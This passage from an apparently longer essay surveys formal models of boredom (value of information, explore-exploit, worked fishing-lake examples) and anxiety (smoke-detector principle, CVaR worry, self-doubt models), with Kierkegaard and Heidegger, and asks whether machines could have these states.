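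Like Simon's case for interrupts, both accounts are weaker for agents that can do many things at once. A machine that could rehearse in one process while acting in another would have no reason to stop and rest. A program that could use a copy of itself to explore would lose little by keeping the original at work.

### Engagement, prediction and set points

In Elpidorou's functional theory, boredom instead serves to restore satisfactory cognitive engagement, and opportunity costs are only one influence on whether engagement is satisfactory. A bored person can therefore escape boredom without leaving the task, by thinking differently about its value or by turning it into a game. The theory also distinguishes boredom from frustration, which drives a person to keep trying to overcome an obstacle. It allows that boredom can fail to restore engagement, as during a long shift that offers no way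 out, when boredom continues until the situation changes or the person sinks into something like apathy or resignation.

The predictive-processing account of boredom starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors by learning or acting. Defenders of the theory add that people also track how fast their errors are shrinking and compare that rate with the rate they expect. On this account, boredom arises when learning goes more slowly than expected. This is their answer to the objection that the theory seems to imply people should love a dark, silent room, where nothing would ever surprise them. A beginner at chess may be bored by tic-tac-toe, which has no more errors to correct, and also by a grandmaster's game, where the beginner makes many prediction errors but can't reduce them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity signal, which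 rewards artificial agents for learning progress, rests on a similar idea.

A third proposal compares boredom to feeling cold. In *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) suggest that people try to keep their mental engagement within a certain range, much as the body regulates its temperature. Boredom, effort and anxiety are among the signals that a person has left this range. Unlike normal body temperature, the range can move with experience. If it moves too high, hardly anything is engaging enough, which may explain why some people are bored so often. People also learn to foresee boredom and avoid it, for instance by taking a book to the airport. The proposal fits well with the functional theory of Elpidorou, who co-wrote the paper.

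### Where the predictions differ

All of these accounts predict that tasks that are much too easy or much too hard will bore people, so evidence of that pattern does not favor any one of them, though evidence from other cases might.

Suppose an employer doubles the pay for a dull job. In Agrawal's model, Q rises, so boredom should fall. In the simplest predictive account, boredom should stay the same, because money doesn't make a worker learn faster. The set-point account is compatible with either result, since Trudel and colleagues allow motivation and meaning to affect the right amount of engagement. Agrawal and colleagues cite Westgate and Wilson (2018), who found that people rated the same task less boring when good performance earned a donation to charity. This counts against the simplest predictive account, but it doesn't show that reward alone reduces boredom, because a donation also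 gives the task meaning.

In a second case, two people do the same filing, know the same things about their alternatives and expect the same future, but one has just left a hectic newsroom. Trudel and colleagues would expect the journalist to be more bored, because the newsroom has raised the range of engagement she needs. The predictive account would probably also predict more boredom for her, since she has come to expect faster progress. Agrawal's equation has no term for past stimulation, so it predicts equal boredom.

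The models differ most clearly over an agent that already knows exactly how rewarding every activity is, in a world that never changes. In Agrawal's model, information has no value to this agent, so it settles on the most rewarding activity and is never bored again. Under the set-point account, it might be bored for a very long time, because nothing engages it, unless its range gradually shifted downwards. The predictive account suggests that it would be bored at first and recover as it stopped expecting to learn. In Elpidorou's theory, whether it would be bored depends on whether it needs cognitive engagement.

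Trudel and colleagues describe the drive to be engaged as a basic *human* need. An engineer could build a similar need into a machine, but their account doesn't imply that an intelligent machine would have it otherwise. Agrawal's model better supports the general-intelligence view because it derives boredom from the aim of maximizing reward with incomplete knowledge. In that model, however, boredom disappears when there is nothing useful left to discover.

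### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent need not get bored. He accepts that every such agent faces the explore-exploit trade-off, but argues that people explore because they get bored, and that an ideal agent could explore differently. He also ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities whose loss would take most of the value out of the future.

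His argument relies on the difference between *instrumental value*, which something has as a means to another end, and *terminal value*, which it has for its own sake. Evolution may have given people boredom because it made them explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. They want a steady supply of novelty that gives them new insights, somewhere between small changes of detail and changes to their most general activities. Nobody minds that breathing is repetitive, and a sensible person doesn't tire of learning from evidence, though they do it every day. But playing the same level of a video game forever would be unbearable, even if the colours on the screen changed slightly.

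Yudkowsky contrasts this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would explore without being bored. It would first devote a lot of resources to searching for better methods, then shift them to production as the search yielded less. At every stage, it would repeat the best method found so far. He also imagines aliens who spend their lives playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever made, while machines without feelings look for a better one.

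One commenter on the essay doubted that even humans want so much novelty, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, because these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. If some people do care little for novelty and still manage their lives well, that is one more reason to doubt, as Yudkowsky does, that intelligence requires a craving for it.

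### Tyler's reply

Tim Tyler replied in the comments on the essay that Yudkowsky's example was misleading. The paperclip maker stops exploring because it has nothing useful left to find. An efficient agent that still has most of its options left to explore will avoid returning to the same few, which Tyler considers the main sign of boredom. He therefore regards boredom as a universal instrumental value, useful to agents with almost any goal. He later added that the search could last a very long time. An agent that wanted to spread through the galaxy, for example, would need experiments on an enormous scale to learn how to do it well.

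According to Tyler, Yudkowsky responded to roughly this point in a 2011 recording. Yudkowsky said that ideal decision makers would indeed converge on one solution to the explore-exploit trade-off, but that this solution would lead to a future people would find boring and worthless. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky asserted this with hardly any argument.

Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Both think an efficient agent explores while exploring is useful, and neither thinks it must enjoy novelty for itself. Tyler uses the word "boredom" for the behaviour, and called the question of subjective boredom a side issue when a reader pressed him, while Yudkowsky reserves the word for the human desire. They also disagree about whether a bored civilisation would be a better one. Models of exploration can't settle that, but they can address how long an efficient agent goes on exploring.

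### Two lakes

Suppose an agent fishes in one of two lakes each day and wants to catch as many fish as possible. The near lake always yields 5 fish a day. The agent has never tried the far lake, which has a 0.3 probability of being a lake that yields 10 fish every day and otherwise yields none. Neither lake ever changes, so the agent can learn the far lake's daily yield in a single visit.

The first visit yields 3 fish on average, 2 fewer than a day at the near lake. But there is a 0.3 chance that the agent will catch 5 extra fish on every later day, which is worth 1.5 fish per day on average. If n days remain, counting today, the visit is worthwhile when

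1.5 × (n − 1) > 2

which is true if three or more days remain. In Agrawal's terms, Gain is 1.5 and Need is n − 1.

| Days left | Expected catch, near lake only | Expected catch, far lake tried today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 |
| 30 | 150 | 191.5 |

If the visit is worthwhile at all, the agent should go at once, so that it has as many days as possible to use what it learns. With thirty days left, it explores for one day and spends the other twenty-nine at whichever lake is better. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker does the same on a larger scale. Yudkowsky also asks in passing whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time to use what they discover. The calculation is relevant to that question because an agent with two days left should stay at the near lake.

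More lakes would not necessarily keep the agent exploring. Suppose there are a thousand untried lakes, each with the same 0.3 chance of yielding 10 fish a day. If the agent has plenty of time, it tries new lakes until it finds a good one, which takes between three and four attempts on average. Then it stops, with more than 99% of the lakes probably still unexplored, because none of them can be better than the one it has. Tyler's condition therefore needs to be narrower. A mostly unexplored world gives an efficient agent a reason to explore only if it might contain something better than the agent's best option so far, by enough to justify the search.

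### When the world changes

Now suppose that each night there is a one in ten chance that the far lake starts afresh, again with a 0.3 chance of yielding 10 fish a day and otherwise none. The agent learns its state only by fishing there. If it finds the lake empty today, the probability that the lake will be good d days from now is

p(d) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^d)

This is 3% after one day, 8% after three and almost 20% after ten.

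A good spell ends on any given night with probability 0.07, the 0.1 chance of a fresh start multiplied by the 0.7 chance that it leaves the lake empty. Good spells therefore last about 14.3 days on average. Each good day yields 5 fish more than the near lake, so finding the lake at the start of a good spell is worth about 71 fish. The agent also loses one day's catch of 5 fish, either at once if the lake is still empty or, if the lake is good, on the day it arrives to find the good spell over.

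With a long future ahead, going back once is therefore better than never going back when 71.4 × p(d) is greater than 5. This requires p(d) to be above 7%, which it reaches after three days. But the agent does better to wait longer, because each further day at the near lake raises p(d) and a wasted trip loses 5 fish. The best policy is to return ten days after each time the agent finds the other lake empty, so it never stops exploring. This raises the average catch from 5 fish a day to about 5.7.

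How often the agent should explore depends heavily on the speed of change. If the chance of a fresh start is one in a hundred each night, the agent should wait about 27 days before it tries again, and it averages about 6.2 fish a day because good spells last much longer. If the chance is one in two, it should never go back, because good spells end too soon to justify the trips. For these lakes, exploration stops being worthwhile once the nightly chance exceeds about 43%.

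Agrawal and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze:

VOI(s) = U₀ × (1 − e^(−kN))

U₀ is the greatest uncertainty the agent can have about place s, N is the number of trials since it last visited s, and k reflects how quickly it expects things to change. The value of information drops to zero after a visit and then grows back. The rewards at the two ends of the maze switched places at intervals, and the agent earned the most when k was moderate.

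Tyler is therefore right about worlds that change at a moderate pace, and Yudkowsky is right about worlds that stay fixed or change too quickly to follow. Real agents mostly live in the first kind, and they can seldom be sure that they have found the best method. Some exploration probably remains efficient for them indefinitely, which is more than the story of the paperclip maker suggests. But it could be a small and very dull part of what they do. The fishing agent travels between the same two lakes forever, whereas a bored person would want a third lake, or something to do other than fishing.

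### What a rule for switching leaves open

If an engineer works out the best policy here in advance, the agent can follow it without estimating anything. It needs only a counter that sends it back to the far lake on the tenth day. An engineer cannot do this for every situation that a general intelligence might meet, so such an agent would need some way to judge for itself when to switch. The mathematics supports this part of the general-intelligence view, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to resemble human boredom.

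The model doesn't show that boredom has to be unpleasant. The agent compares the values of its options, and only the differences between them affect what it does. If it scores each day by how far the catch falls short of 10 fish, the near lake scores −5 every day, and the far lake scores 0 or −10. None of the scores is positive now, yet the agent makes exactly the same trips. The model also doesn't establish whether a poor option pushes the agent away or a promising one attracts it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that boredom drives people out of uninformative tasks while curiosity draws them into informative ones, and they leave open whether the two are mirror images. An agent with curiosity alone could follow the model's rule.

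Elpidorou argues that boredom is unpleasant because lapses of attention feel bad, and so does the effort of concentrating when better options are available. This is plausible for people, but it assumes that effort and inattention already feel bad, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a machine. People can also remain bored in a meeting they cannot leave. An agent that only wanted to choose well would gain nothing from a signal to leave in that situation, unless the signal helped it plan an escape or avoid the next meeting.

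The models also do not show that an efficient agent would feel anything. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the experiences people report as boredom and fatigue reflect quantities in their equations. If that is correct, human boredom tracks one of those quantities, but a program could track the same quantity and make the same choices without feeling anything.

Novelty valued for itself is easier to test for, because it changes behaviour. On the fifteenth day in the unchanging world, we could offer the fishing agent a day at a beautiful new lake that it knows contains no fish. An agent that explores only to catch more fish will refuse, because it would give up 5 fish and learn nothing it could use, whereas an agent bored in Yudkowsky's sense might well accept.

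Human boredom seems to be a mixture of the two. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that interest in familiar things returns with time, so that strawberries are a pleasure again after six months without them. The value of information also recovers with time in a changing world, but strawberries have not changed in six months, and the person eating them does not expect to learn anything. Perhaps evolution gave people a rough rule that things become worth trying again after a while, and made following it enjoyable. An engineer who could give an agent a more exact rule would not need to make following it enjoyable.

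## Formal models of anxiety

Most models of anxiety compare the harm done by two mistakes, reacting to a danger that isn't there and failing to react to one that is. Failing to react to a real danger usually does far more harm, and much of what looks irrational in anxiety follows from that difference. Models of boredom instead compare the present activity with its alternatives.

### The smoke-detector principle

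In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares anxiety to a smoke detector, whose frequent false alarms are a small price for not missing a fire. Suppose that an animal hears a noise behind a bush. Fleeing costs it 200 units of energy, whatever made the noise, and keeps it completely safe. If it stays and the noise came from a lion, it loses 20,000 units. If p is the probability of a lion, staying costs 20,000 × p on average, so the animal should flee whenever

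p > 200 / 20,000 = 0.01

When the chance of a lion is exactly 1%, fleeing and staying both carry an average loss of 200. If an animal flees from a hundred such noises, its alarm is working properly even though, on average, only one is a lion and 99 are harmless.

Nesse writes that 99% of all responses will be false alarms when the threshold is 1%, but this is true only of responses to noises right at the threshold. If half the noises carry a 1% chance of a lion and half carry a 50% chance, about 75 flights in 100 are false alarms. An earlier paper by Nesse, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, limits a similar figure to flights "at this response threshold". The threshold also depends on how well the response works. Nesse's general rule in Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004) is that a defence is worthwhile when it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. If fleeing saved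 the animal from only half of all lions, the animal should flee only when the chance of a lion is at least 2%.

The same noise should not always have the same effect. Bateson, Brilot and Nettle (2011), in *Anxiety*, calculate how strong the evidence of a threat must be before an animal responds:

threshold = (chance of no threat / chance of threat) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose one bush in a thousand hides a lion. With the figures above, an animal should flee from a noise only if the noise is at least about ten times as likely when a lion is there as when there is none. If fresh tracks raise the chance of a lion to one in a hundred, the animal should flee even from a noise that is equally likely either way. Injury also justifies fleeing on weaker evidence, because a lame animal loses more by missing a threat.

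Uncertainty is essential to this model, since an animal that always knew what was behind the bush would have no false alarms. Limited time matters too. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* explains, in discussing Nesse's impala example, that an animal with enough time could investigate before deciding, but being slow is dangerous. Scarce computation plays almost no part. Nesse points out that the animal doesn't have to calculate probabilities; it only needs some system that responds to how likely the danger is.

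### Anxiety as entropy

Nesse's animal is uncertain about one thing and has two options. The entropy model of uncertainty, a theory from psychology, treats anxiety as the experience of a broader uncertainty about what one is perceiving and what to do. This uncertainty is greatest when several interpretations or actions are about equally likely. Clear goals and beliefs reduce it by ruling some of them out.

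Entropy is a measure of how evenly probability is spread over a set of options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Suppose the accountant finds a missed call from the care home. She might ring back, text her brother, drive over or carry on with the ledger. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If ringing back has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. It is lower because she has nearly decided to ring back, although she still has four options.

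This account explains anxiety by uncertainty alone, which it describes as a challenge for any organism. The formula has no term for a deadline or a shortage of computation. The theory therefore appeals to defenders of the general-intelligence view, because any agent that perceives and acts will sometimes have high entropy.

Entropy, however, does not measure what is at stake. A choice between two equally appealing flavours of ice cream has an entropy of 1 bit. A biopsy result with a 1% chance of cancer has an entropy of 0.08 bits, but the person waiting for it is probably much more anxious. A defender could reply that a bad result would also unsettle the patient's work, finances and plans, so the total uncertainty is larger than it looks. This seems right, but then the amount of anxiety depends on how much the patient's life would change for the worse, and the formula has no term for whether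 a change is good or bad.

### Why hesitating can be optimal

Anxious animals often hesitate even when it seems to gain them nothing. In a standard laboratory test, a rat learns that a signal means food is available, but that going to the food sometimes brings an electric shock. The shock is equally likely whenever the rat arrives, and the food may disappear, so a rat that has decided to go should go at once. Rats hesitate anyway, and drugs that relieve anxiety make them hesitate less.

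Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, argues that the rat is behaving sensibly if it expects the laboratory to resemble the wild. There, food may also attract a predator, which loses interest after waiting in vain. The expected value of arriving after a delay t is

Z(t) = P_G(t) × G + P_L(t) × L

G is the value of the food and P_G(t) is the chance that it is still there. L is the loss from an attack, a negative number, and P_L(t) is the chance of that loss. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack falls faster than the chance that the food is still there.

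Suppose the food is worth 10 and has a 10% chance of disappearing each second. In the first two cases below, the chance of an attack starts at 50% and halves every second. In the third, it stays at 10%.

| Delay in seconds | Fading threat, attack costs 20 | Fading threat, attack costs 40 | Constant threat, attack costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | −10.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 7.00 |
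| 2 | 5.60 | 3.10 | 6.10 |
| 3 | 6.04 | 4.79 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 5.31 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 5.59 | 5.28 | 3.90 |

The best delay is three seconds when the animal would lose 20 in an attack and four seconds when it would lose 40. If the threat is constant, the animal should go at once, however much it could lose. So the model predicts that a bigger possible loss will lengthen the delay only in agents that expect threats to fade.

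Bach tested this on 83 people in four experiments. Players collected tokens that were worth money and soon disappeared, while a virtual predator slept nearby. If it woke and caught them, they lost every token from that round. The threat was constant, as in the last column, so hesitation gained them nothing. Players still moved more slowly when the predator was more likely to wake and when they had more tokens to lose. The same happened when a lever and bursts of static replaced the predator, although players were faster overall, averaging 501 milliseconds instead of 576. In a later study, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition* (2016), Bach found that people adjusted their hesitation to the consequences they had experienced, which suggests that hesitation isn't a fixed reflex.

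The evidence that players expected the threat to fade is indirect. Bach worked out what they would have had to expect to delay as they did, and notes that a good fit to the delays doesn't prove they expected it. The evidence linking the delays to felt anxiety is mixed. Players' general tendency to be anxious changed how strongly threat affected the delay, but how anxious they felt just before the game made no difference.

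In this model too, uncertainty about the predator causes the agent to hesitate. Limited time discourages hesitation, because the food may vanish, and limited computation plays no part. Hesitation also depends on the agent living, or having lived, in a particular kind of world. An agent that had only ever met constant threats would have no reason to hesitate, however intelligent it was. On this point the model fits the evolved-animal view better than the general-intelligence view.

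### Worry as planning for the worst

People also worry about distant dangers. In *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020), Gagne and Dayan propose that a worrier is planning well for someone with an exaggerated aversion to risk. They returned to the idea in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022).

Their measure of risk comes from finance. An ordinary decision maker ranks plans by their average result. One who uses *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, ranks them by the average of the worst results only. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review, defines it as

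CVaR_ζ(G) = E[G | G ≤ v_ζ(G)]

G is the total reward, E means the average, and v_ζ(G) is the cut-off below which the worst fraction ζ of results fall. CVaR is the ordinary average when ζ is 1, and it approaches the worst possible result as ζ approaches 0.

Suppose a shopkeeper has a free evening. She can plan a sale, which will earn an extra 10 whatever happens, or plan for a fire, which has a 1% chance of happening and would cost 1,000. Planning for the fire would halve its cost. On average, that is worth 1% of 500, or 5, so she should plan the sale. But if she considers only the worst 5% of possible futures, the fire makes up a fifth of them, so planning for it is worth a fifth of 500, or 100, while the sale is still worth 10.

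The next evening she faces the same choice. By her standard, thinking about the fire again is better than planning the sale if it would reduce the damage by more than another 50. For a shopkeeper who uses the ordinary average, it would have to reduce the damage by more than 1,000, which is more than the fire could cost. The first shopkeeper spends many evenings thinking about the fire and the second spends none, even though they may agree that the chance of a fire is 1%.

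Worry can build up further over a series of risks. Suppose a traveller has to cross two bridges, each with a 10% chance of a 100-minute delay. The total delay averages 20 minutes over all journeys and 110 minutes over the worst 10% of them. If the traveller plans for the worst 10% of outcomes at each bridge separately, he assumes a delay at both and allows for 200 minutes, which happens on one journey in a hundred.

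If a traveller who judges whole journeys is delayed at the first bridge, he has already had his share of bad luck, so he judges the second bridge by its true odds and expects only ten more minutes there. In a summary of a talk, Dayan calls such effects "justified gambler's fallacies".

Some data suggest that people plan in this way. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) reanalysed a well-known task in which people make two choices in a row for uncertain rewards. They found strong risk aversion, which people's tendency to repeat earlier choices had hidden. *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits* found, in an initial study and a replication, that the CVaR setting that best fitted people's choices was related to how much they ruminated. Neither result shows directly that worriers spend their thinking time as the shopkeeper does. The review *Computational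 perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a test that comes closer. When only a reward was at stake, people prone to worry found it harder to disregard information about punishments.

Worry requires uncertainty in this model, but uncertainty doesn't determine how much weight to give the worst outcomes. That weight is a preference, which can differ between two agents with the same knowledge. Limited thinking time explains why worry crowds out other thoughts, since a shopkeeper with unlimited time could plan for everything. A general intelligence need not give the worst outcomes extra weight. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the average reward, so the agent with the highest score would prepare for disasters only in proportion to their likelihood and severity.

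### Doubting one's own later choices

In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) ask why anxious people start avoiding things so early, since an agent that can avoid a danger later has little reason to avoid it now. For example, cars are dangerous to pedestrians, but someone who can rely on traffic signals is hardly any safer staying at home.

Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that anxious people don't trust themselves to make the right choice when the time comes. In their model, an agent values an action a in situation s as follows:

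Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) × [w × best(s′) + (1 − w) × worst(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The values of the best and worst actions available in s′ are best(s′) and worst(s′). The weight w measures the agent's confidence in itself. At w = 1 the agent expects to choose the best action, and at w = 0 the worst.

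A man is invited to a party, where he can choose to have a pleasant conversation, worth 10, or tell a humiliating story, worth −30. If he fully trusts himself to choose well (w = 1) and there is no discounting, going in is worth 10. With w = 0.7, it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so he would rather go home, which is worth 0. But he also doubts that he will go home once he reaches the door, so taking the bus there is worth 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.6. Accepting the invitation, which might lead to taking the bus, is worth −0.18. Accepting, taking the bus and going in therefore all have negative value, even though he could avoid telling the story at every step.

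Zorowitz and colleagues' model explains several findings. In one task, people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon but lose it all if the balloon bursts. Anxious people tend to stop earlier, and so do the simulated pessimists, because they expect to go on too long. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, people more prone to anxiety fled earlier from slow predators, which left them time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked immediately. The model predicts this difference, which a general dislike of danger would not explain. Zorowitz and colleagues also predict that anxious people will care less about having a choice for its own sake, but they had not tested this.

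The pessimism need not be about oneself. Zorowitz and colleagues note that an agent would behave in much the same way if it expected the world to respond unpredictably or doubted that it knew what situation it was in.

Anxiety in this model comes from resolving uncertainty pessimistically. It doesn't come from time pressure or limited computation, since the simulated agents evaluate every possibility in full. But limited computation could make some self-doubt reasonable. An agent that sometimes has to decide in a hurry will make mistakes, so the right value of w for it is below 1. This gives the general-intelligence view some support, although a realistic agent would expect to make its usual mistakes rather than take the worst available action.

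### Having something to lose

In these models, uncertainty leads to caution only when the agent also has enough to lose. In Nesse's model, if fleeing uses up 200, an animal that would lose only 200 by being caught does worse by fleeing unless capture is certain, in which case it breaks even. Bach's players almost always went for the first token, when they had nothing to lose, and became more reluctant as their tokens accumulated. The entropy account omits this condition, which is why it has trouble explaining the ice cream example.

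An agent can have something to lose other than a life or a body. A chess program can lose a game, and on Legg and Hutter's definition every intelligent agent has a reward that it might fail to get. But a strong alarm requires one outcome that is much worse than the others and hard to reverse. If the animal could restore itself from a copy, so that it lost only 250 in an encounter with a lion, it should ignore every noise that is less than 80% likely to be a lion.

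Animals always meet this stronger condition, because death ends their chances of reproducing. A machine with ambitious long-term plans would probably meet it too, since destruction would prevent it from carrying them out. A machine that translated one document and then stopped might be just as intelligent but have very little reason for anxiety.

### When anxiety is excessive

Nesse reasons that an alarm may be working properly even if it goes off ninety-nine times for nothing, so unnecessary anxiety isn't evidence of a disorder. He adds that this explains why doctors can often suppress defences safely but occasionally do serious harm, as when a patient develops pneumonia after drugs suppress a cough. Bateson and colleagues identify generalised anxiety disorder with an unusually low threshold for anxiety. They leave open whether the threshold is faulty or suits a dangerous life, and think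 that some patients "are correct to be anxious". Some people may also have too little anxiety. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with little tendency to anxiety survive less well than those in the middle of the range, partly because more of them have accidents as young adults.

The main argument of that paper is that good learning can trap an unlucky individual in excessive anxiety. Suppose that one valley in five is dangerous, with a 50% chance of an attack on each outing, and the rest are fairly safe, with a 5% chance. An animal attacked on its first outing should raise its estimate that the valley is dangerous from 20% to 71%. If it then stays in its burrow, it learns nothing more. In a safe valley, one animal in twenty will have this bad luck and may never discover its mistake. An animal that is too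 bold keeps going out, so it eventually discovers its own. This explains why excessive anxiety lasts longer than excessive boldness. The choice between going out and staying in is the same explore-exploit trade-off that boredom involves.

Zorowitz and colleagues instead trace the fault to a false belief about oneself or the world. As their simulated agent learns, negative values spread until it expects no reward anywhere and stops acting. They compare this to the way anxiety often precedes depression. They also suggest why anxiety returns after treatment. Therapy may correct the belief, but the man in the example would still assign low values to buses and invitations, and would have to relearn each one. In Gagne and Dayan's model, by contrast, a worrier may have an extreme preference without any false beliefs.

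Behaviour alone may not show which model is right. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* fitted models to mice's cautious exploration, but could not distinguish mice that expected more danger from mice that gave bad outcomes more weight.

These explanations aren't specific to humans or animals. A machine that learned from its own experience could fall into the same trap as the animal in the burrow, unless it could also learn from other machines that had kept going out.

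### Is a cautious rule anxiety?

A household smoke detector follows Nesse's rule, but nobody thinks it is anxious. If his model fully describes anxiety, then anxiety is trivial. The model seems to leave out lasting vigilance, biased attention and negative valence, which are features of human and animal anxiety.

Lasting vigilance nearly follows from Bateson and colleagues' equation. Dangers tend to persist, so an animal that has seen fresh tracks should remain easily startled until the chance of a lion falls again. The equation doesn't explain why the animal shouldn't be equally watchful all the time, which is that watching takes time and energy from feeding. Scarcity therefore matters here in a way it did not in the original rule. An ordinary smoke detector has no such state, but an engineer could easily build one that became more sensitive for an hour after each alarm. It would behave slightly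 more like an anxious animal, but most people would still not call it anxious.

Biased attention follows only for agents that cannot attend to everything. The shopkeeper thinks about the fire because she has only one evening and gives the worst cases extra weight. Anxious people also tend to judge threats as more likely than others do, which a good decision rule doesn't require. Nesse's animal can run from a noise that it correctly judges 99% likely to be harmless. The shopkeeper treats a 1% risk as though it were 20%, so an observer who saw only her choices might think she overestimated the risk, even though she knows the true figure.

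None of the models shows why anxiety has to feel unpleasant. Nesse argues that it does because unpleasantness motivates animals to escape and to avoid similar situations in future, and he points out that people born unable to feel pain die early. But these people lack the warning as well as the unpleasantness, so their early deaths don't show that a warning has to be unpleasant.

Zorowitz and colleagues' model perhaps comes closest, because situations acquire a negative value before anything bad has happened, much as the invitation fills the man with dread. But the minus sign is arbitrary, as it was for the fishing agent. Adding 100 to every outcome would change none of the man's choices, and the model would make the same predictions about someone who felt nothing.

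## Arguments that boredom and anxiety belong to humans

Many philosophers and scientists would say that an agent that feels nothing isn't anxious, however closely its choices match a model of anxiety. They disagree about what else anxiety requires. Suggestions include freedom, a sense of self, learned concepts, an evolutionary past and a living body. Different creatures have different combinations of these. Some arguments that seem to be about humans also apply to rats, and others could apply to a machine.

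### Kierkegaard on anxiety and freedom

In *The Concept of Anxiety* (1844), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard distinguished anxiety from fear, as psychologists do now, but on different grounds. For him, fear always has a definite object. The University of Copenhagen's *The Ambiguity of Anxiety* explains that, in his view, a stork or a giraffe can be afraid but never anxious, however dangerous its life is, because anxiety concerns becoming oneself. He thought that neither animals nor angels could be anxious, and that humans can be because they are a synthesis of body and soul.

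Kierkegaard compared anxiety to the dizziness of someone looking down into an abyss. Jean-Paul Sartre later refined the comparison. A walker on a cliff path may fear slipping, but he is anxious that he might jump, because only his own choice prevents it. This helps explain why Kierkegaard, in an 1842 journal entry, called anxiety a desire for what one fears.

Kierkegaard also connected anxiety with the future. In a passage quoted in *Anxiety, Freedom, and the Future of the Past* (2015), he writes that someone who is anxious about a past misfortune is really anxious that it may happen again. Psychologists would agree, but for Kierkegaard the future is troubling because it depends on what one will choose. If the accountant worries that her father has fallen, Kierkegaard would probably call that fear. She would be anxious in his sense if she wondered whether to give up her job to look after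 her father, and what kind of daughter she would be if she didn't.

The argument therefore requires an agent that can represent its future choices as its own and still open, and that cares what it will become by making them. Kierkegaard calls the capacity that sets humans apart "spirit". Rasmussen (2025), in *Kierkegaard, Spirit, and the Definition of the Human in the Lily-Bird Discourses*, traces a change in the term's meaning in his religious writings from 1846 to about 1851. Spirit at first means reflecting on and relating to oneself, and later an unreflective orientation towards "the unconditional". Psychologists could look for self-reflection in an ape, and engineers could try to build it, but a test for the later kind of spirit is much harder to imagine. Kierkegaard's book on anxiety came before this change, so self-reflection is probably the capacity that matters here.

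Zorowitz and colleagues' formal model already captures part of what Kierkegaard describes. The man in the model turns down a party because he distrusts his own later choices, so the danger lies in his own freedom. The simulated agent, though, has no desire to tell the humiliating story and no concern about what sort of person it is. An agent with both would come much closer to what Kierkegaard describes, and his argument doesn't show that it would have to be human. He assumes that animals lack the capacity, without offering evidence about them. He also doesn't address the claim that animals are anxious in the less demanding sense of anticipating an uncertain threat.

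### Heidegger's three forms of boredom

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave boredom a similar role in a lecture course of 1929–30. He called the kind of being that humans are *Dasein*, a being whose own existence is an issue for it. He thought moods make the world accessible to *Dasein* by determining how things matter to it. In *The First Form of Boredom*, he says that people find a dull book itself boring, so boredom isn't simply an event inside them. He rejects the idea that the book causes boredom as cold causes the mercury in a thermometer to sink.

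Elpidorou (2023), in *Boredom, as a Concept in Phenomenology*, explains the three forms that Heidegger distinguished:

- *Being bored by something* is the familiar kind, as when a patient waits for a doctor's appointment. Time drags, and nothing in the room is worth doing.
- *Being bored with something* is harder to notice. Heidegger's example is a dinner party with good food and pleasant company, after which a guest gets home and realises that he was bored all evening. He had given his time to something that had no connection with his own past or future.
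- *Profound boredom* covers everything. Heidegger expresses it as "it is boring for one", with an "it" like the one in "it is snowing". None of a person's projects matters to them any longer, and even their name, age and occupation seem to belong to nobody in particular.

Heidegger values profound boredom because a person who has lost interest in every particular possibility may notice that they are free to choose how to exist. He recommends letting ourselves be bored instead of driving boredom off with pastimes.

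The three forms require different capacities. The waiting patient has to want something to do and notice time passing. The dinner guest also needs an idea of his own life against which he can judge the evening wasted, and profound boredom requires an agent that can question its existence as a whole. Formal models of boredom mostly describe situations like the waiting room. Gros's program resembles the dinner guest in that it classifies a game as boring only after finishing it, but it has no life of its own against which to judge the game.

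Even the boredom of a waiting room may require an experience of duration. Elpidorou draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who argued that people hear a melody because each moment of experience includes the notes just past and an expectation of those to come. When nothing holds a person's attention, there is little to retain or expect, so these parts of the moment blur together and the present seems long. If this account is right, measuring time isn't enough for this kind of boredom, since a computer can measure an hour exactly without the hour seeming long. But the account doesn't require language or a concept of oneself, so many animals might be capable of this boredom too.

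### Heidegger on the bee

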